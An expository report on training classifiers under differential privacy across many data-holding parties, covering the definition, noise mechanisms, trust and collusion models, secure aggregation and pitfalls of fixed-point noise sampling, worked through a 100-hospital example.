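# Training a classifier under differential privacy on records held by many parties

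## The problem and what differential privacy promises

A hospital with the records of 500 patients can use them to train a classifier, a program that takes a patient's measurements and predicts a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the patient will be readmitted within a month. With so few records, the predictions will be poor. A hundred such hospitals hold 50,000 records, enough for a far better classifier, but privacy law and their duty to patients keep them from pooling them. Banks that want to detect fraud face the same obstacle. In differentially private distributed learning, organisations train one classifier on all their records while each keeps its own. They add random noise at some point so that the result gives little evidence of whether any one person's record was used.

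In *Multiparty Differential Privacy via Aggregation of Locally Trained Classifiers*, Pathak, Rane and Raj (2010) consider a set of organisations, called parties, that each hold a dataset and want a classifier trained on the union of their datasets. They require that no party share its data with another party or any outsider, and that nobody be able to reverse-engineer the finished classifier to learn about any single record.

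Removing names and pooling the remaining data does not meet these conditions. *Differential Privacy* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) recounts the best-known failure. In the mid-1990s, a Massachusetts agency released health data on state employees without names, addresses or social security numbers. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, compared the data with Cambridge's voter register, at a cost of $20. Six people in the city shared the governor's date of birth. Three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in the governor's postcode. This identified the governor's medical records, which Sweeney sent to his office.

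### What the weights and the messages give away

Suppose, then, that every record stays in its hospital and only the products of training leave. To see what those products contain, it helps to have a particular classifier in view, and logistic regression is the usual choice. Each record is a pair (x, y). Here x is a list of d numbers such as age and blood pressure, scaled so that its length ‖x‖ is at most 1, and y is +1 if the patient came back and −1 if not. The classifier is a list of d weights, w. It predicts +1 when wᵀx, the sum of the measurements each multiplied by its weight, is positive. Training on n records means finding the w that minimises

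J(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ wᵀxᵢ)) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The first term is the average loss: near zero for a record that w places firmly on the correct side, large for one on the wrong side. The second is a penalty on large weights, of strength λ, which keeps w from fitting the quirks of the training records. The general name for this recipe is regularised empirical risk minimisation, and Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, worked out how to make it private when one organisation holds all the data. (Pathak and colleagues write the penalty without the ½, so the same λ pulls twice as hard in their formulas.)

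No closed formula gives the best w. Gradient descent finds it by starting at w = 0 and repeatedly taking a small step against the gradient, the direction in which J rises fastest. Stochastic gradient descent saves work by computing each step from one record or a small random batch. For a single record, as Nikolov and Thaine (2020), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, derive in their lecture notes, the gradient of the loss is

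−y x / (1 + exp(y wᵀx))

This gradient is the patient's record multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. At the first step, where w = 0, that number is plus or minus one half, so a hospital that sends out the gradient for one record reveals every value in it, halved and possibly with the signs flipped. Averaging over a larger batch obscures individual records but does not make them safe. *SoK* (Oualha, 2025), a review of privacy technologies, describes attackers who adjust dummy records until their gradients resemble the real ones.

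The finished weights leak too. At the minimum the gradient of J is zero, and rearranging that condition gives

nλw = Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ / (1 + exp(yᵢ wᵀxᵢ))

so the weights are themselves a weighted sum of the training records. An observer who knows w, λ and 499 of the 500 records can subtract the known terms, and what remains is a multiple of the last patient's record. Few attackers know that much. But weaker ones also get somewhere. In a membership inference attack the attacker tries to find out whether a given record was in the training data, which for a classifier trained only on HIV patients is already a diagnosis. Oualha puts the success of such attacks down mainly to overfitting, and adds that models tend to memorise rare cases, which exposes minorities in particular. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues, in *Distributed Learning without Distress* (2018), cite attacks that recover specific features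 of individual records from a model's parameters, and neural networks that store sensitive parts of their training data.

Secure multi-party computation is a family of cryptographic protocols that let several parties compute an agreed function of their private inputs and learn only its output. If the hospitals ran all of training inside such a protocol, no one would see a gradient, but the output would be exactly the w that ordinary training produces, and it could reveal just as much about the records. Fioretto and colleagues illustrate the problem with a company of 25 employees that announces an average salary of $500,000, then hires Rick and announces a new average of $505,000. Anyone who sees both averages can calculate that Rick earns 26 × 505,000 − 25 × 500,000 = $630,000, even if the company computed them under the best encryption there is. Pathak and colleagues raised the same objection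 for classifiers, where an adversary can guess at a record whose absence would have shifted the decision boundary and then check the guess against outside information.

Secure computation therefore meets the first of the two conditions but not the second. The parties need protection for both the learned model and whatever they reveal during training, as *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization* (2019) also stresses. How much of each protection they need depends on who sees which message.

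### The definition

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, addresses the second condition. It starts from pairs of neighbouring datasets: two datasets of the same size that differ in one record. A randomised procedure M, such as a training algorithm with noise in it, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if for every pair of neighbours D and D′, and every set S of possible outcomes,

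Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With δ = 0, this is pure ε-differential privacy. Because D and D′ can swap places, replacing one patient's record with another's can then raise or lower the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. At ε = 0, the output cannot depend on the data, which makes it perfectly private but useless. The constraint weakens as ε grows.

Ordinary training fails the definition for every ε. It is deterministic, so it produces a given w from D with probability 1 and, if the changed record affects the result, from D′ with probability 0, and no finite multiple of 0 reaches 1. Training must therefore include some randomness. The inequality must also hold for all pairs of neighbours, however unusual, and the guarantee does not depend on what an attacker knows or can compute.

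Some authors, including Fioretto and colleagues, define neighbours by adding or removing a record instead of replacing one. Replacing a record amounts to one removal and one addition, so a guarantee of ε under add-or-remove can be as weak as 2ε under replacement. Two published values of ε are comparable only if they use the same convention. All the calculations below use replacement, as do Chaudhuri and colleagues and Jayaraman and colleagues.

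The slack δ needs to be small because a procedure can satisfy the definition and still publish entire records. For example, a procedure that publishes each record in full with probability δ, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies the definition with ε = 0. On N records with δ = 1/N, it exposes one patient on average. Fioretto and colleagues therefore advise a δ much smaller than 1/N. For 50,000 records, 1/N is 0.00002, so 10⁻⁶ would be a reasonable choice.

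Under an (ε, δ) guarantee, for any failure probability δ′ larger than δ, the pure guarantee holds outside the failures with ε′ = log((δ′e^ε + δ)/(δ′ − δ)). *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (Sørensen, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) gives this exact conversion. The common paraphrase "ε holds, except with probability δ" is close but not quite correct. With ε = 0.5, δ = 10⁻⁶ and δ′ = 10⁻⁵, ε′ is about 0.66, so one may read the guarantee as "0.66, except once in a hundred thousand runs".

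### What ε = 0.5 and ε = 5 allow

ε is easier to interpret as a limit on what an observer can learn. Suppose an observer already assigns some probability to a certain patient's record being in the training data, and then sees the classifier. Under pure differential privacy, this can raise or lower the odds by a factor of at most e^ε, which is 1.65 for ε = 0.5 and 148 for ε = 5. The appendix to *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) gives the upper bound on the observer's updated probability as σ(ε + log prior odds), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts log odds to a probability. Sørensen and colleagues reach an equivalent bound for an observer who knows every participant but one.

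| Belief before | Belief after, ε = 0.5 | Belief after, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% to 1.6% | 0.007% to 60% |
| 10% | 6.3% to 15.5% | 0.07% to 94.3% |
| 50% | 37.8% to 62.2% | 0.7% to 99.3% |

An observer who was undecided remains close to undecided at ε = 0.5 but may become practically certain at ε = 5.

*Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*, a survey by Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025), restates the definition as a limit on the error rates of any test for whether a person's record was used. The false positive rate plus e^ε times the false negative rate must be at least 1 − δ, and the same holds with the two rates exchanged. If δ is negligible, an attacker who accepts wrongly flagging 5% of the people whose records were not used can correctly flag at most 8.2% of those whose records were used when ε = 0.5, and at most 99.4% when ε = 5. If the attacker accepts a false positive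 rate of only 0.1%, these limits fall to 0.16% and 15%.

These are upper bounds for the worst dataset and the best-informed attacker. A classifier trained at ε = 5 may in practice resist every known attack, but the proof no longer rules out a successful one. When δ is above zero, the bounds can also occasionally fail. Sørensen and colleagues simulated these failures for Gaussian noise and found that they occurred several orders of magnitude less often than their theoretical limit allows.

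Differential privacy limits only the difference that one record makes, so it does not stop people from applying a classifier's general findings to individuals. If the classifier shows that patients with kidney disease tend to return, an insurer can apply that finding to a patient with kidney disease whose record nobody used. Differential privacy also does not make identification impossible. When NIST, the US standards institute, published its guidelines for evaluating differential privacy guarantees, it gave the claim that identification is impossible as an example of what a software vendor might say, and it noted that a lack of standards hampers the technology's adoption. A buyer should ask for the ε, the δ and the definition of neighbours.

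### Sensitivity and noise

How much noise a computation needs depends on how far one record can move its result. The sensitivity of a function f is the largest such movement,

Δ = max ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖ over all neighbours D and D′

The number of patients over 60 has sensitivity 1. If ages lie between 0 and 100, the average age of n patients has sensitivity 100/n, which is 0.2 years for one hospital with 500 patients and 0.002 years for 50,000 patients.

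The Laplace mechanism releases f(D) plus a random number z whose density is proportional to exp(−|z|ε/Δ). If moving from D to D′ shifts the true answer by at most Δ, the density at any output changes by a factor of at most exp(Δ · ε/Δ) = e^ε, which is the privacy guarantee. The noise has scale Δ/ε and standard deviation √2 · Δ/ε. Chaudhuri and colleagues mistakenly call the scale the standard deviation. For the average age in one hospital at ε = 0.5, the scale is 0.4 years and the standard deviation is 0.57 years.

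For weights and gradients, which are lists of numbers, Chaudhuri and colleagues use a version that draws a random vector b with density proportional to exp(−‖b‖ε/Δ), where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. All directions are equally likely, and the average length of b is dΔ/ε, where d is the number of weights. The noise therefore grows with the number of weights, a problem that affects every method for large models.

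The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise to each number. Its standard deviation must exceed

σ = Δ √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

with Δ again in Euclidean length, and it gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy with δ above zero. For the average age, with δ = 10⁻⁶, σ is 2.1 years, nearly four times the spread of the Laplace noise and for a weaker guarantee. For long lists the comparison reverses. If each of d numbers can shift by the same amount, separate Laplace noise on each has to cover the sum of the shifts, which grows with d, whereas Gaussian noise has to cover only their Euclidean length, which grows with √d. At δ = 10⁻⁶ the Gaussian is the quieter of the two from about 15 numbers upwards. One restriction often goes unnoticed: this classical formula holds only for ε below 1, as Sørensen and colleagues state it, so nobody should put ε = 5 into it. Other versions of the mechanism exist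 for that range.

### Repeated releases and later processing

Suppose the hospitals release two results from the same records, one with ε₁ and one with ε₂. The probability of a particular pair of results is the product of two probabilities. Changing one record changes these probabilities by factors of at most e^(ε₁) and e^(ε₂), so the pair is (ε₁ + ε₂)-differentially private. This rule, called basic composition, extends to any number of releases, including ones that the hospitals choose after looking at earlier results, and the δs also add.

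In training, a hundred noisy gradients at ε = 0.5 each add up to ε = 50, which is too large to give meaningful protection. To keep the total at 0.5, each gradient can use only ε = 0.005, which requires a hundred times as much noise. Tighter rules for adding up the privacy loss allow much less noise for the same total, and noisy gradient training would hardly be practical without them.

When the unit of protection is a single record, the guarantee is weaker for a person with several records. If k records change together, the factor becomes e^(kε). With ε = 0.5 per record, a patient who has one record at each of three hospitals has a guarantee of ε = 1.5.

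Processing a private output does not weaken its privacy guarantee. Anyone can round the released weights, combine them with public data or run the classifier on a million new patients, and the result satisfies the same (ε, δ), as long as the processing does not use the original records again. Many projects overlook this condition. Trying ten values of λ and keeping the one that does best on held-back patient records violates it, so Chaudhuri and colleagues developed a separate private procedure for tuning.

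### Where the noise can enter, and the running example

The noise can go in three places in training. Output perturbation trains normally and adds noise to the finished weights. Objective perturbation adds a random term to J and then minimises the altered function exactly. Gradient perturbation adds noise to every gradient that training uses.

This report compares methods on the same running example, in which 100 parties hold 500 records each, or 50,000 in all. The classifier is the logistic regression above with λ = 0.01, and the target is ε = 0.5. The last parameter, G, bounds the length of the gradient of one record's loss. That gradient is the record times a number smaller than 1 in absolute value, and no record is longer than 1, so G = 1.

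Two sensitivities follow. Replacing one of n records changes the average gradient, at any fixed w, by at most 2G/n. That is 0.004 for one party's records and 0.00004 for all of them together. For the finished weights, let w be the minimum on D and w′ the minimum on D′. At w the gradient of J on D is zero, so the gradient on D′ is at most 2G/n there. The penalty gives J a curvature of at least λ in every direction, which means that its gradient grows by at least λ for each unit of distance from the minimum. So w and w′ can lie no further apart than

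2G/(nλ)

which is 0.4 for one party and 0.004 for the pooled records. A larger λ would lower the sensitivity, at the price of holding the weights closer to zero than the data warrant.

The figure of 0.4 is large relative to the weights. Because J(0) = log 2, the best w has length at most √(2 log 2/λ), or about 11.8. If a single hospital with 20 measurements per patient adds Chaudhuri and colleagues' noise to its own weights at ε = 0.5, the noise vector has an average length of 20 × 0.4/0.5 = 16. This is longer than any weights the hospital could have found, so the classifier is worthless. Noise calibrated to all 50,000 records has an average length of 0.16.

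## Deciding whom to trust, what to protect and where the noise is made

Noise calibrated to all 50,000 records does little harm to the classifier, but it must be added to a result computed from everyone's records, and the hospitals may not trust anyone to see that result without the noise. They therefore need to decide what the guarantee protects and which participants it must hold against before they pick a training method. In the running example, these two decisions can change the amount of noise by a factor of several hundred.

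### One record or one party

The choice of neighbouring datasets determines what the guarantee protects. Under record-level privacy, neighbours differ in one record at one party, while under party-level privacy they differ in everything one party holds.

*Private Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server* (Lowy and Razaviyayn, 2021) matches the unit of privacy to the kind of party. A phone holds many text messages from one owner, so protecting the owner means protecting everything on the phone. A hospital holds the records of many patients, each of whom needs protection, but the hospital itself usually has no reason to hide that it took part. Record-level privacy is therefore the natural choice for hospitals, banks and schools. It does not conceal facts about a party as a whole, so a bank that wants to keep its overall fraud rate secret would need party-level privacy or some other safeguard.

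Party-level privacy requires much more noise when there are few parties. For a single release of the average gradient at ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 10.6 times the sensitivity. Replacing one record changes the average over all 50,000 by at most 0.00004, so each coordinate needs noise of 0.00042. Replacing all 500 records of one hospital can change the average by 2G/100 = 0.02, so each coordinate needs noise of 0.21. Over 20 coordinates, that noise has a length of about 0.95, while the average gradient is never longer than 1, so the noise obscures most of the gradient. With a million phones instead of a hundred hospitals, one party could change the average by only 0.000002, and the noise would hardly matter.

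In theory, a record-level guarantee of ε = 0.5 also covers a whole party, but if 500 records change together, the probability of an output can change by a factor of up to e^250, which gives no practical protection. Party-level privacy simplifies the accounting. Each party clips its whole update and adds noise once per round, so the privacy loss depends on the number of rounds, not on how many gradient steps the party takes in each one, as *Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning* (2025) notes.

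### People with records at several parties

Neither unit fits a patient who has visited three hospitals. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cross-Silo De-Anonymization Under Local Differential Privacy*, define neighbouring datasets as those that differ in all of one person's records at every party. They confirm that the privacy losses add up across parties, and each party's loss is multiplied by the number of records it holds on that person. If each of three hospitals holds two records on a patient, ε = 0.5 per record becomes ε = 3 for the patient, and an observer's odds on a guess about the patient can change by a factor of about 20.

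These are worst-case limits, and Liu and Li also asked when an attacker could actually pick one person out of a population of N. In their model, each party releases one bit related to the person and flips it with probability 1/(1 + e^ε). The number of parties needed to make identification feasible grows in proportion to log N/ε². For 50,000 people and ε = 0.5, log N/ε² is about 43. The threshold is this number times a constant not specified in the theorem, so three hospitals are well below it. Above the threshold, parties acting separately cannot prevent identification by any choice of such noise. The result assumes one record per party and independent noise, and it covers single bits, so it does not apply directly to trained classifiers.

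The parties can set the budget by person instead of by record. If nobody has more than three records in total, training at ε = 0.17 per record keeps each person's total ε to about 0.5 or less. Enforcing that limit requires matching patients across hospitals, which reveals who was treated where unless the matching runs under encryption. In *SoK: Enhancing Cryptographic Collaborative Learning with Differential Privacy*, Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026) classified 22 designs that combine cryptography with differential privacy and found that only 27% protect people who contribute several records. They add that privacy law is concerned with individuals, not records.

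### Whom the guarantee should hold against

With a trusted aggregator, the hospitals send exact gradients and the aggregator adds noise once. Anyone who sees only the finished classifier then learns little about any record. But as Lowy and Razaviyayn stress, this arrangement does not protect against someone who gains access to the aggregator or reads the messages in transit.

A weaker assumption is that everyone is honest-but-curious, meaning that they follow the protocol but study whatever they receive. Curious participants may also collude by pooling what they know. In *Dropout-Robust Mechanisms for Differentially Private and Fully Decentralized Mean Estimation*, Sabater, Ben Mokhtar and Ramon (2025) formalize this by treating every message that a colluding party sent or received as part of the output, and requiring differential privacy for the data of the remaining, honest parties.

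Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa (2026), in *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation*, consider which trust assumption suits hospitals. Hospitals know one another and can sign agreements before training, which gives some reason to trust them. The aggregator is the greater risk because it may see every intermediate update. Some systems nonetheless encrypt all updates under one key that the hospitals share, so one hospital could expose all the others' updates by passing the key to the aggregator. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues propose a scheme in which each hospital has its own key and the encryption holds even if the aggregator colludes with all hospitals but one.

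Participants who cheat may break the protocol by leaving out their noise, sending false gradients to spoil the classifier, or reporting a wrong total. Some protocols withstand cheating but require more resources. Most of the designs that Capano and colleagues classified assume that participants follow the protocol.

Lowy and Razaviyayn take a middle position for hospitals, in which patients trust their own hospital and nobody else. The complete record of messages each hospital sends must satisfy differential privacy with respect to one patient's record, whatever the other parties do. The final classifier is then protected too, because post-processing preserves differential privacy. Under the strictest alternative, local differential privacy, patients add noise before even their own hospital sees the data. Capano and colleagues note that a Google telemetry system of this kind missed a signal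 common to a million users, despite billions of reports.

### Why trust determines accuracy

A hospital that trusts nobody outside has to add enough noise to protect its own message. Imtiaz, Mohammadi and Sarwate (2019), in *Distributed Differentially Private Computation of Functions with Correlated Noise*, compare this with a single draw of noise on the pooled result. Let m parties hold equally many records, and let τ² be the variance of the noise that one party needs for its own average. The aggregator averages m independent noises, so the variance of the result is

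m · τ²/m² = τ²/m

If one trusted participant held all the records, the sensitivity would be m times smaller. The noise could have standard deviation τ/m, and hence variance

τ²/m²

The ratio of the variances is m, so mistrust makes the standard deviation of the noise √m times larger. One hospital's average gradient has sensitivity 0.004 and needs noise with standard deviation 0.042. Averaging over 100 hospitals reduces this to 0.0042, ten times the 0.00042 that would be enough with a single draw.

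The same factor appears in the best accuracy that any algorithm can reach. Theorists measure accuracy by excess risk, the amount by which a classifier's expected loss on new records exceeds that of the best possible weights. For convex losses, m parties with n similar records each, and d weights, Lowy and Razaviyayn proved matching upper and lower bounds. Leaving out constants and most logarithmic factors, the optimal excess risk when patients trust only their own hospital is

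1/√(mn) + √(d log(1/δ)) / (εn√m)

and with a trusted aggregator it is

1/√(mn) + √(d log(1/δ)) / (εnm)

The first term is the error from learning from a finite sample, which remains even without privacy. The second is the error that privacy adds. In the running example with 20 weights, the first term is 0.0045, and the second is 0.0066 without a trusted aggregator and 0.00066 with one. With 1,000 weights, the second term rises to 0.047 without a trusted aggregator and 0.0047 with one. Because the constants are unknown, these figures are useful only for comparison, but they suggest that doing without a trusted aggregator is tolerable for small models and badly harms the accuracy of large ones. For strongly convex losses, which include that of logistic regression with its penalty, doing without a trusted aggregator multiplies the privacy term by m instead of √m.

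These bounds assumed that all hospitals draw their patients from the same population. For the case where populations differ, Lowy and Razaviyayn had only a weaker upper bound for general convex losses. *Private Heterogeneous Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server Revisited* (Gao, Lowy and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm that reaches the optimal rate for these losses however much the hospitals' data differ. It also needs far fewer rounds of communication. Without constants and logarithms, its formula gives about 15 rounds for the running example, compared with 50,000 for the earlier optimal algorithm. For losses that are not convex, such as those of neural networks, *Private Non-Convex Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server* (2022) gives algorithms under the same trust assumption. For one class of these losses, they come close to the optimal rate for strongly convex losses.

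The hospitals can also recover the lost factor without trusting a complete aggregator. Lowy and Razaviyayn show that when the hospitals' data are alike, a shuffler, which mixes the messages so that nobody can tell who sent which, is enough to reach the rate of a trusted aggregator. The messages must still carry some noise, because anonymity alone does not create differential privacy. Secure aggregation goes further and hides the individual messages completely.

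### Adding noise to a sum that nobody sees

Secure aggregation can use masks that cancel when the messages are added. Suppose hospitals A, B and C hold the numbers 5, 9 and 4 and calculate modulo 100, adding or subtracting 100 until each result is between 0 and 99. A and B agree on the secret number 37, A and C on 62, and B and C on 18. In each pair, the first hospital adds the secret to its number and the second subtracts it. A sends 5 + 37 + 62 = 104, which becomes 4. B sends 9 − 37 + 18 = −10, which becomes 90, and C sends 4 − 62 − 18 = −76, which becomes 24. If the secrets are random, each message alone is a random number. The three messages add up to 118, which becomes 18, the correct total.

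The aggregator learns this total exactly, so the parties must add noise before sending their messages. Independent Gaussian variables add up to another Gaussian whose variance is the sum of theirs, so Gaussian noise is easy to split. If the total needs variance σ², each of m parties draws a share with variance σ²/m, adds it to its own number, masks the result and sends it. A hospital in the running example adds noise of 0.0042 to its average gradient, a tenth of what it would need on its own. After averaging, the noise is 0.00042, exactly as with a trusted aggregator. The hospital's share of the noise would protect its message poorly without the mask. Laplace noise can also be split, with each party adding the difference of two draws from a gamma distribution with shape 1/m. These differences add up to one Laplace draw.

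The alternative is to draw the noise inside a secure multi-party computation. Two or more servers first receive the hospitals' gradients in pieces that look random separately and give the true values only when added. The servers then proceed as follows:

1. Each server picks random bits, and the protocol combines them into random numbers u₁ and u₂ between 0 and 1. Nobody knows these numbers as long as one server keeps its bits secret.
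2. The servers jointly compute √(−2 ln u₁) · cos(2πu₂), working only on pieces. This formula, the Box–Muller transform, turns two uniform random numbers into one standard Gaussian draw.
3. They multiply the draw by σ, add it to the hidden sum and reveal only the noisy total.

When noise is sampled inside the protocol, no participant knows any part of it, so none can subtract it. However, Capano and colleagues found that making one Gaussian sample this way takes about a thousand times as long as drawing it locally. In their tests with 100 parties and a small neural network, a training step took 0.25 seconds with noise from shares and 3.11 seconds with noise from inside the protocol. When servers also computed the gradients under encryption, the step took about 1,237 seconds with noise from shares, and sampling inside the protocol added only 2 seconds.

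A compromise with less overhead uses an extra server that draws the noise in plaintext and sends it encrypted to whoever holds the hidden sum. Capano and colleagues estimate that this adds about 10% to a training step. The extra server may learn either the noise or the noisy total, but not both, because it could then subtract the noise to recover the hidden sum.

### When parties collude or drop out

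Each hospital knows its own share of the noise and can subtract it from the published total, which the masks do not prevent. One hospital out of 100 can remove only 1% of the noise variance this way. If 50 of the 100 pool their shares, they can remove half the variance. The standard deviation of the noise protecting the other hospitals then falls by a factor of √2, and ε rises from 0.5 to 0.71.

To keep the promise, the parties must size their shares so that the honest ones alone supply σ². With m parties of which t may collude, each share needs variance

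σ²/(m − t)

For t = 50 this is σ²/50 instead of σ²/100, so the standard deviation of each share, and of the total noise, is √2 times larger. For t = 99, each hospital has to supply the full σ², and the advantage over separate protection is gone. If s parties may also drop out without contributing their noise, the denominator becomes m − t − s. With 50 colluders and 10 dropouts, the standard deviation of each share must be 1.58 times its original value.

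| Where the noise enters | Whom patients need not trust | Noise per coordinate of the average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Each patient protects their own gradient | Anyone, including their own hospital | 0.095 |
| Each hospital protects its own message | The aggregator and all other hospitals | 0.0042 |
| Shares, 50 colluders and 10 absentees | The aggregator and any 50 other hospitals | 0.00067 |
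| Shares, 50 colluders | The aggregator and any 50 other hospitals | 0.00060 |
| Shares, no colluders | The aggregator | 0.00042 |
| One draw inside a protocol | As many servers as the protocol tolerates | 0.00042 |

Capano and colleagues measured how this affects the accuracy of a classifier of handwritten digits. At ε = 1 with 100 parties, noise from inside the protocol gave 87.1% accuracy. Shares that allow for 50 colluders gave 80.0%, and shares that allow for 99 gave 15.2%, little better than guessing among ten digits. Protecting each message separately gave 39.6%. By the variance formula, it should have done no better than shares that allow for 99 colluders, so some of the gap between them probably comes from other details of the experiment. At ε = 8, noise from inside the protocol gave 90.0% and shares that allow for 50 colluders gave 87.7%, so allowing for collusion reduces accuracy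 much less when the privacy target is loose.

The number of parties adding noise matters, as does the share of them that collude. If two servers add the noise instead of the 100 hospitals, protecting against one dishonest server raises the standard deviation by a factor of only √2. When two servers did all of the training under encryption, allowing for one colluding server lowered accuracy at ε = 1 from 95.6% to 95.4%. With this arrangement, the hospitals must be confident that the two servers will not collude with each other.

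Another defence is to hide from each party how much noise it contributes. *Achieving Differential Privacy in Secure Multiparty Data Aggregation Protocols on Star Networks*, by Bindschaedler, Rane and colleagues, argues that colluders must be unable to reduce the noise, as well as unable to learn about other parties' inputs. In its protocol, neither the aggregator nor any party knows how much noise a party contributes, and the parties can detect an aggregator that tries to influence the amount. As Capano and colleagues describe it, each party encrypts several candidate noise values, and an encrypted choice from the server selects one. The overhead grows with the number of candidates, so designers have used such methods only where noise is added once, after training.

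Imtiaz and colleagues avoid the √m penalty differently, with noise that cancels. Each party draws noise of variance τ², the full amount its own message needs. Secure aggregation reveals the total of these draws, and each party subtracts 1/m of it from its own draw, so the adjusted draws sum to zero. Each party then adds a second, independent noise of variance τ²/m. Every message carries noise of variance τ² and can be sent openly, but only the second noises remain in the average, with variance τ²/m², the same as for pooled records. Their proof holds if fewer than a third of the parties collude, or up to 33 out of 100.

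Cancelling noise becomes less accurate when parties drop out. If one of the 100 hospitals drops out after the adjustment, the noise it would have cancelled stays in the total, and the variance roughly doubles. If ten drop out, the variance grows about tenfold. Sabater and colleagues reduce this error by having each party add its value and its noise to the average in small instalments, cancelling earlier noise as it goes, so a party that leaves midway causes only a limited error. Without dropouts, their method is about as accurate as a trusted aggregator.

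Dropouts also cause a problem for masking, because a missing hospital's masks no longer cancel and the total becomes meaningless. Practical protocols therefore have each party give the others pieces of its secrets in advance, so that enough remaining parties can together reconstruct the missing masks.

Some designers accept the full loss of accuracy that comes from having each party protect its own data. In *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, 2026), each party adds enough Laplace noise to protect its own gradient, then splits the noisy gradient among several servers. Collusion cannot weaken the noise that an honest party added. The paper also reports better accuracy than with local noise alone, but splitting the gradients cannot be the reason, because the average of 100 fully noised gradients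 is equally noisy whether or not they are split. For the same guarantee, a scheme of this kind is only as accurate as local noise and also requires cryptography.

### Noise on a computer's number grid

The proofs for Laplace and Gaussian noise assume infinitely precise real numbers. Computers round, which can destroy the privacy guarantee. Secure computation usually represents numbers in fixed point, as whole multiples of a small step such as 2⁻²⁰. Many protocols draw a standard Gaussian on this grid and then multiply it by the required scale s, as in the third step above. *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy* (Fu and Wang, 2026) shows that this multiplication is a serious flaw.

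Suppose s = 3. The standard draw is a whole number of steps, so the scaled noise can only be 0, ±3, ±6 steps and so on. If the true sum is 40 steps with a certain patient's record and 41 without it, the possible outputs include 40, 43 and 46 with the record and 41, 44 and 47 without it, and the two sets never overlap. An observer who knows both candidate sums can therefore tell from a single output whether the record was included. Adding more noise by raising s makes this worse, because it widens the gaps between possible outputs.

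Fu and Wang listed six published designs with this flaw and attacked two of them: Orchard, a system for private statistics, and DP-BREM+, a system for joint training. For scales of 2 or more, they identified the correct dataset almost every time. Under DP-BREM+'s stated total budget of about ε = 1, an attacker choosing between two equally likely datasets should be right at most about 73% of the time. Raising its clipping bound from 10 to 20 left the stated budget unchanged but increased the scale s from 1.5 to 3, where the attack always succeeded.

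This can easily happen in the running example. Adding noise to the sum of all 50,000 gradients and then averaging is mathematically equivalent to averaging first and then adding noise. But if the hospitals add noise to the sum, the sensitivity is 2 and s is about 21, so the noise reaches only about one grid point in 21. If they compute the average first, s is 0.00042 and this gap does not arise.

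One repair is to round the sum to the same coarse grid as the noise, but this loses accuracy. Another is to draw the noise with extra digits, five more bits for s = 21, but this slows every operation. Fu and Wang instead draw a whole number of grid steps directly from a discrete Laplace or Gaussian distribution, so every grid point is possible. For Laplace noise, the binary digits of the number's absolute value are independent, so the servers can generate them all at once, each as a coin toss with a known bias. This cuts the rounds of communication by a factor of several hundred or more, which matters most when messages take a tenth of a second to arrive.

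The speed-up strengthens the case for sampling noise inside a protocol. Capano and colleagues had found discrete sampling at least ten times slower than continuous sampling, and judged sampling inside the protocol impractical for training in which the parties compute their own gradients. In Fu and Wang's tests with two honest-but-curious servers, the old method took 61 seconds to draw a single Gaussian value. The new discrete method was up to 550 times faster for Gaussian noise and up to 1,300 times faster for Laplace noise. In a test with 16 parties, the new method matched the accuracy of a trusted aggregator at every privacy budget they tried.

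Parties that contribute shares need discrete noise too, since masks work on whole numbers. The choice of distribution depends on how the shares add up. A Skellam variable is the difference between two Poisson counts, and the sum of Skellam variables is again Skellam. Discrete Gaussians lack this property, and with 10,000 parties and very small shares their provable privacy loss can be a million times larger than with Skellam noise, according to Capano and colleagues. They recommend Skellam noise for shares because it matches the accuracy of continuous Gaussian noise with 16-bit numbers. It is a poor choice when the noise is generated inside a protocol, because their implementation took about 20 minutes even on a fast local network.

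### What a privacy claim has to state

*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's guidance on how to assess a claim of differential privacy. The final version appeared in March 2025 and replaced a draft from December 2023. It arranges the factors to consider in a "differential privacy pyramid" and describes privacy hazards, which are common pitfalls in turning the mathematics into working systems. For joint training, the things to check include the unit of protection, the assumed collusion and the number grid, since each can change or void a guarantee even when ε looks the same.

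Wei and colleagues tabulate more than 70 papers on private joint training, with privacy budgets from 0.01 to 1,000. The papers differ in whether their methods protect single records or everything a party holds, and in whether they rely on secure aggregation.

For the running example, a complete claim might be that all the noisy sums and the final weights together satisfy (0.5, 10⁻⁶)-differential privacy under replacement of one record, and that no person has more than one record. It would also include the conditions that the guarantee holds against the aggregator and up to 50 colluding hospitals, provided everyone follows the protocol and at most 10 other hospitals drop out, and that each hospital draws its share of the noise from a Skellam distribution on a stated grid. δ must include the small chance that the cryptography fails, so a scheme that relies on encryption cannot offer pure ε-differential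 privacy against an observer with unlimited computing power.

The reviewer then needs to check that the software matches the claim. Fu and Wang inspected the public code of the two systems they attacked and found that neither contained the noise sampler described in its paper. DP-BREM+ drew its noise in an unencrypted simulation, and Orchard's prototype added a single random bit.

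## Averaging classifiers that each party trained alone

Each hospital can train a classifier on its own 500 records and share only the finished weights, so it contributes once instead of sharing gradients at every training step. The hospitals average their weights, add noise to the average and publish the result. Pathak and colleagues proposed this in 2010, and Jayaraman and colleagues credit them with the first differentially private method for learning from several parties' data.

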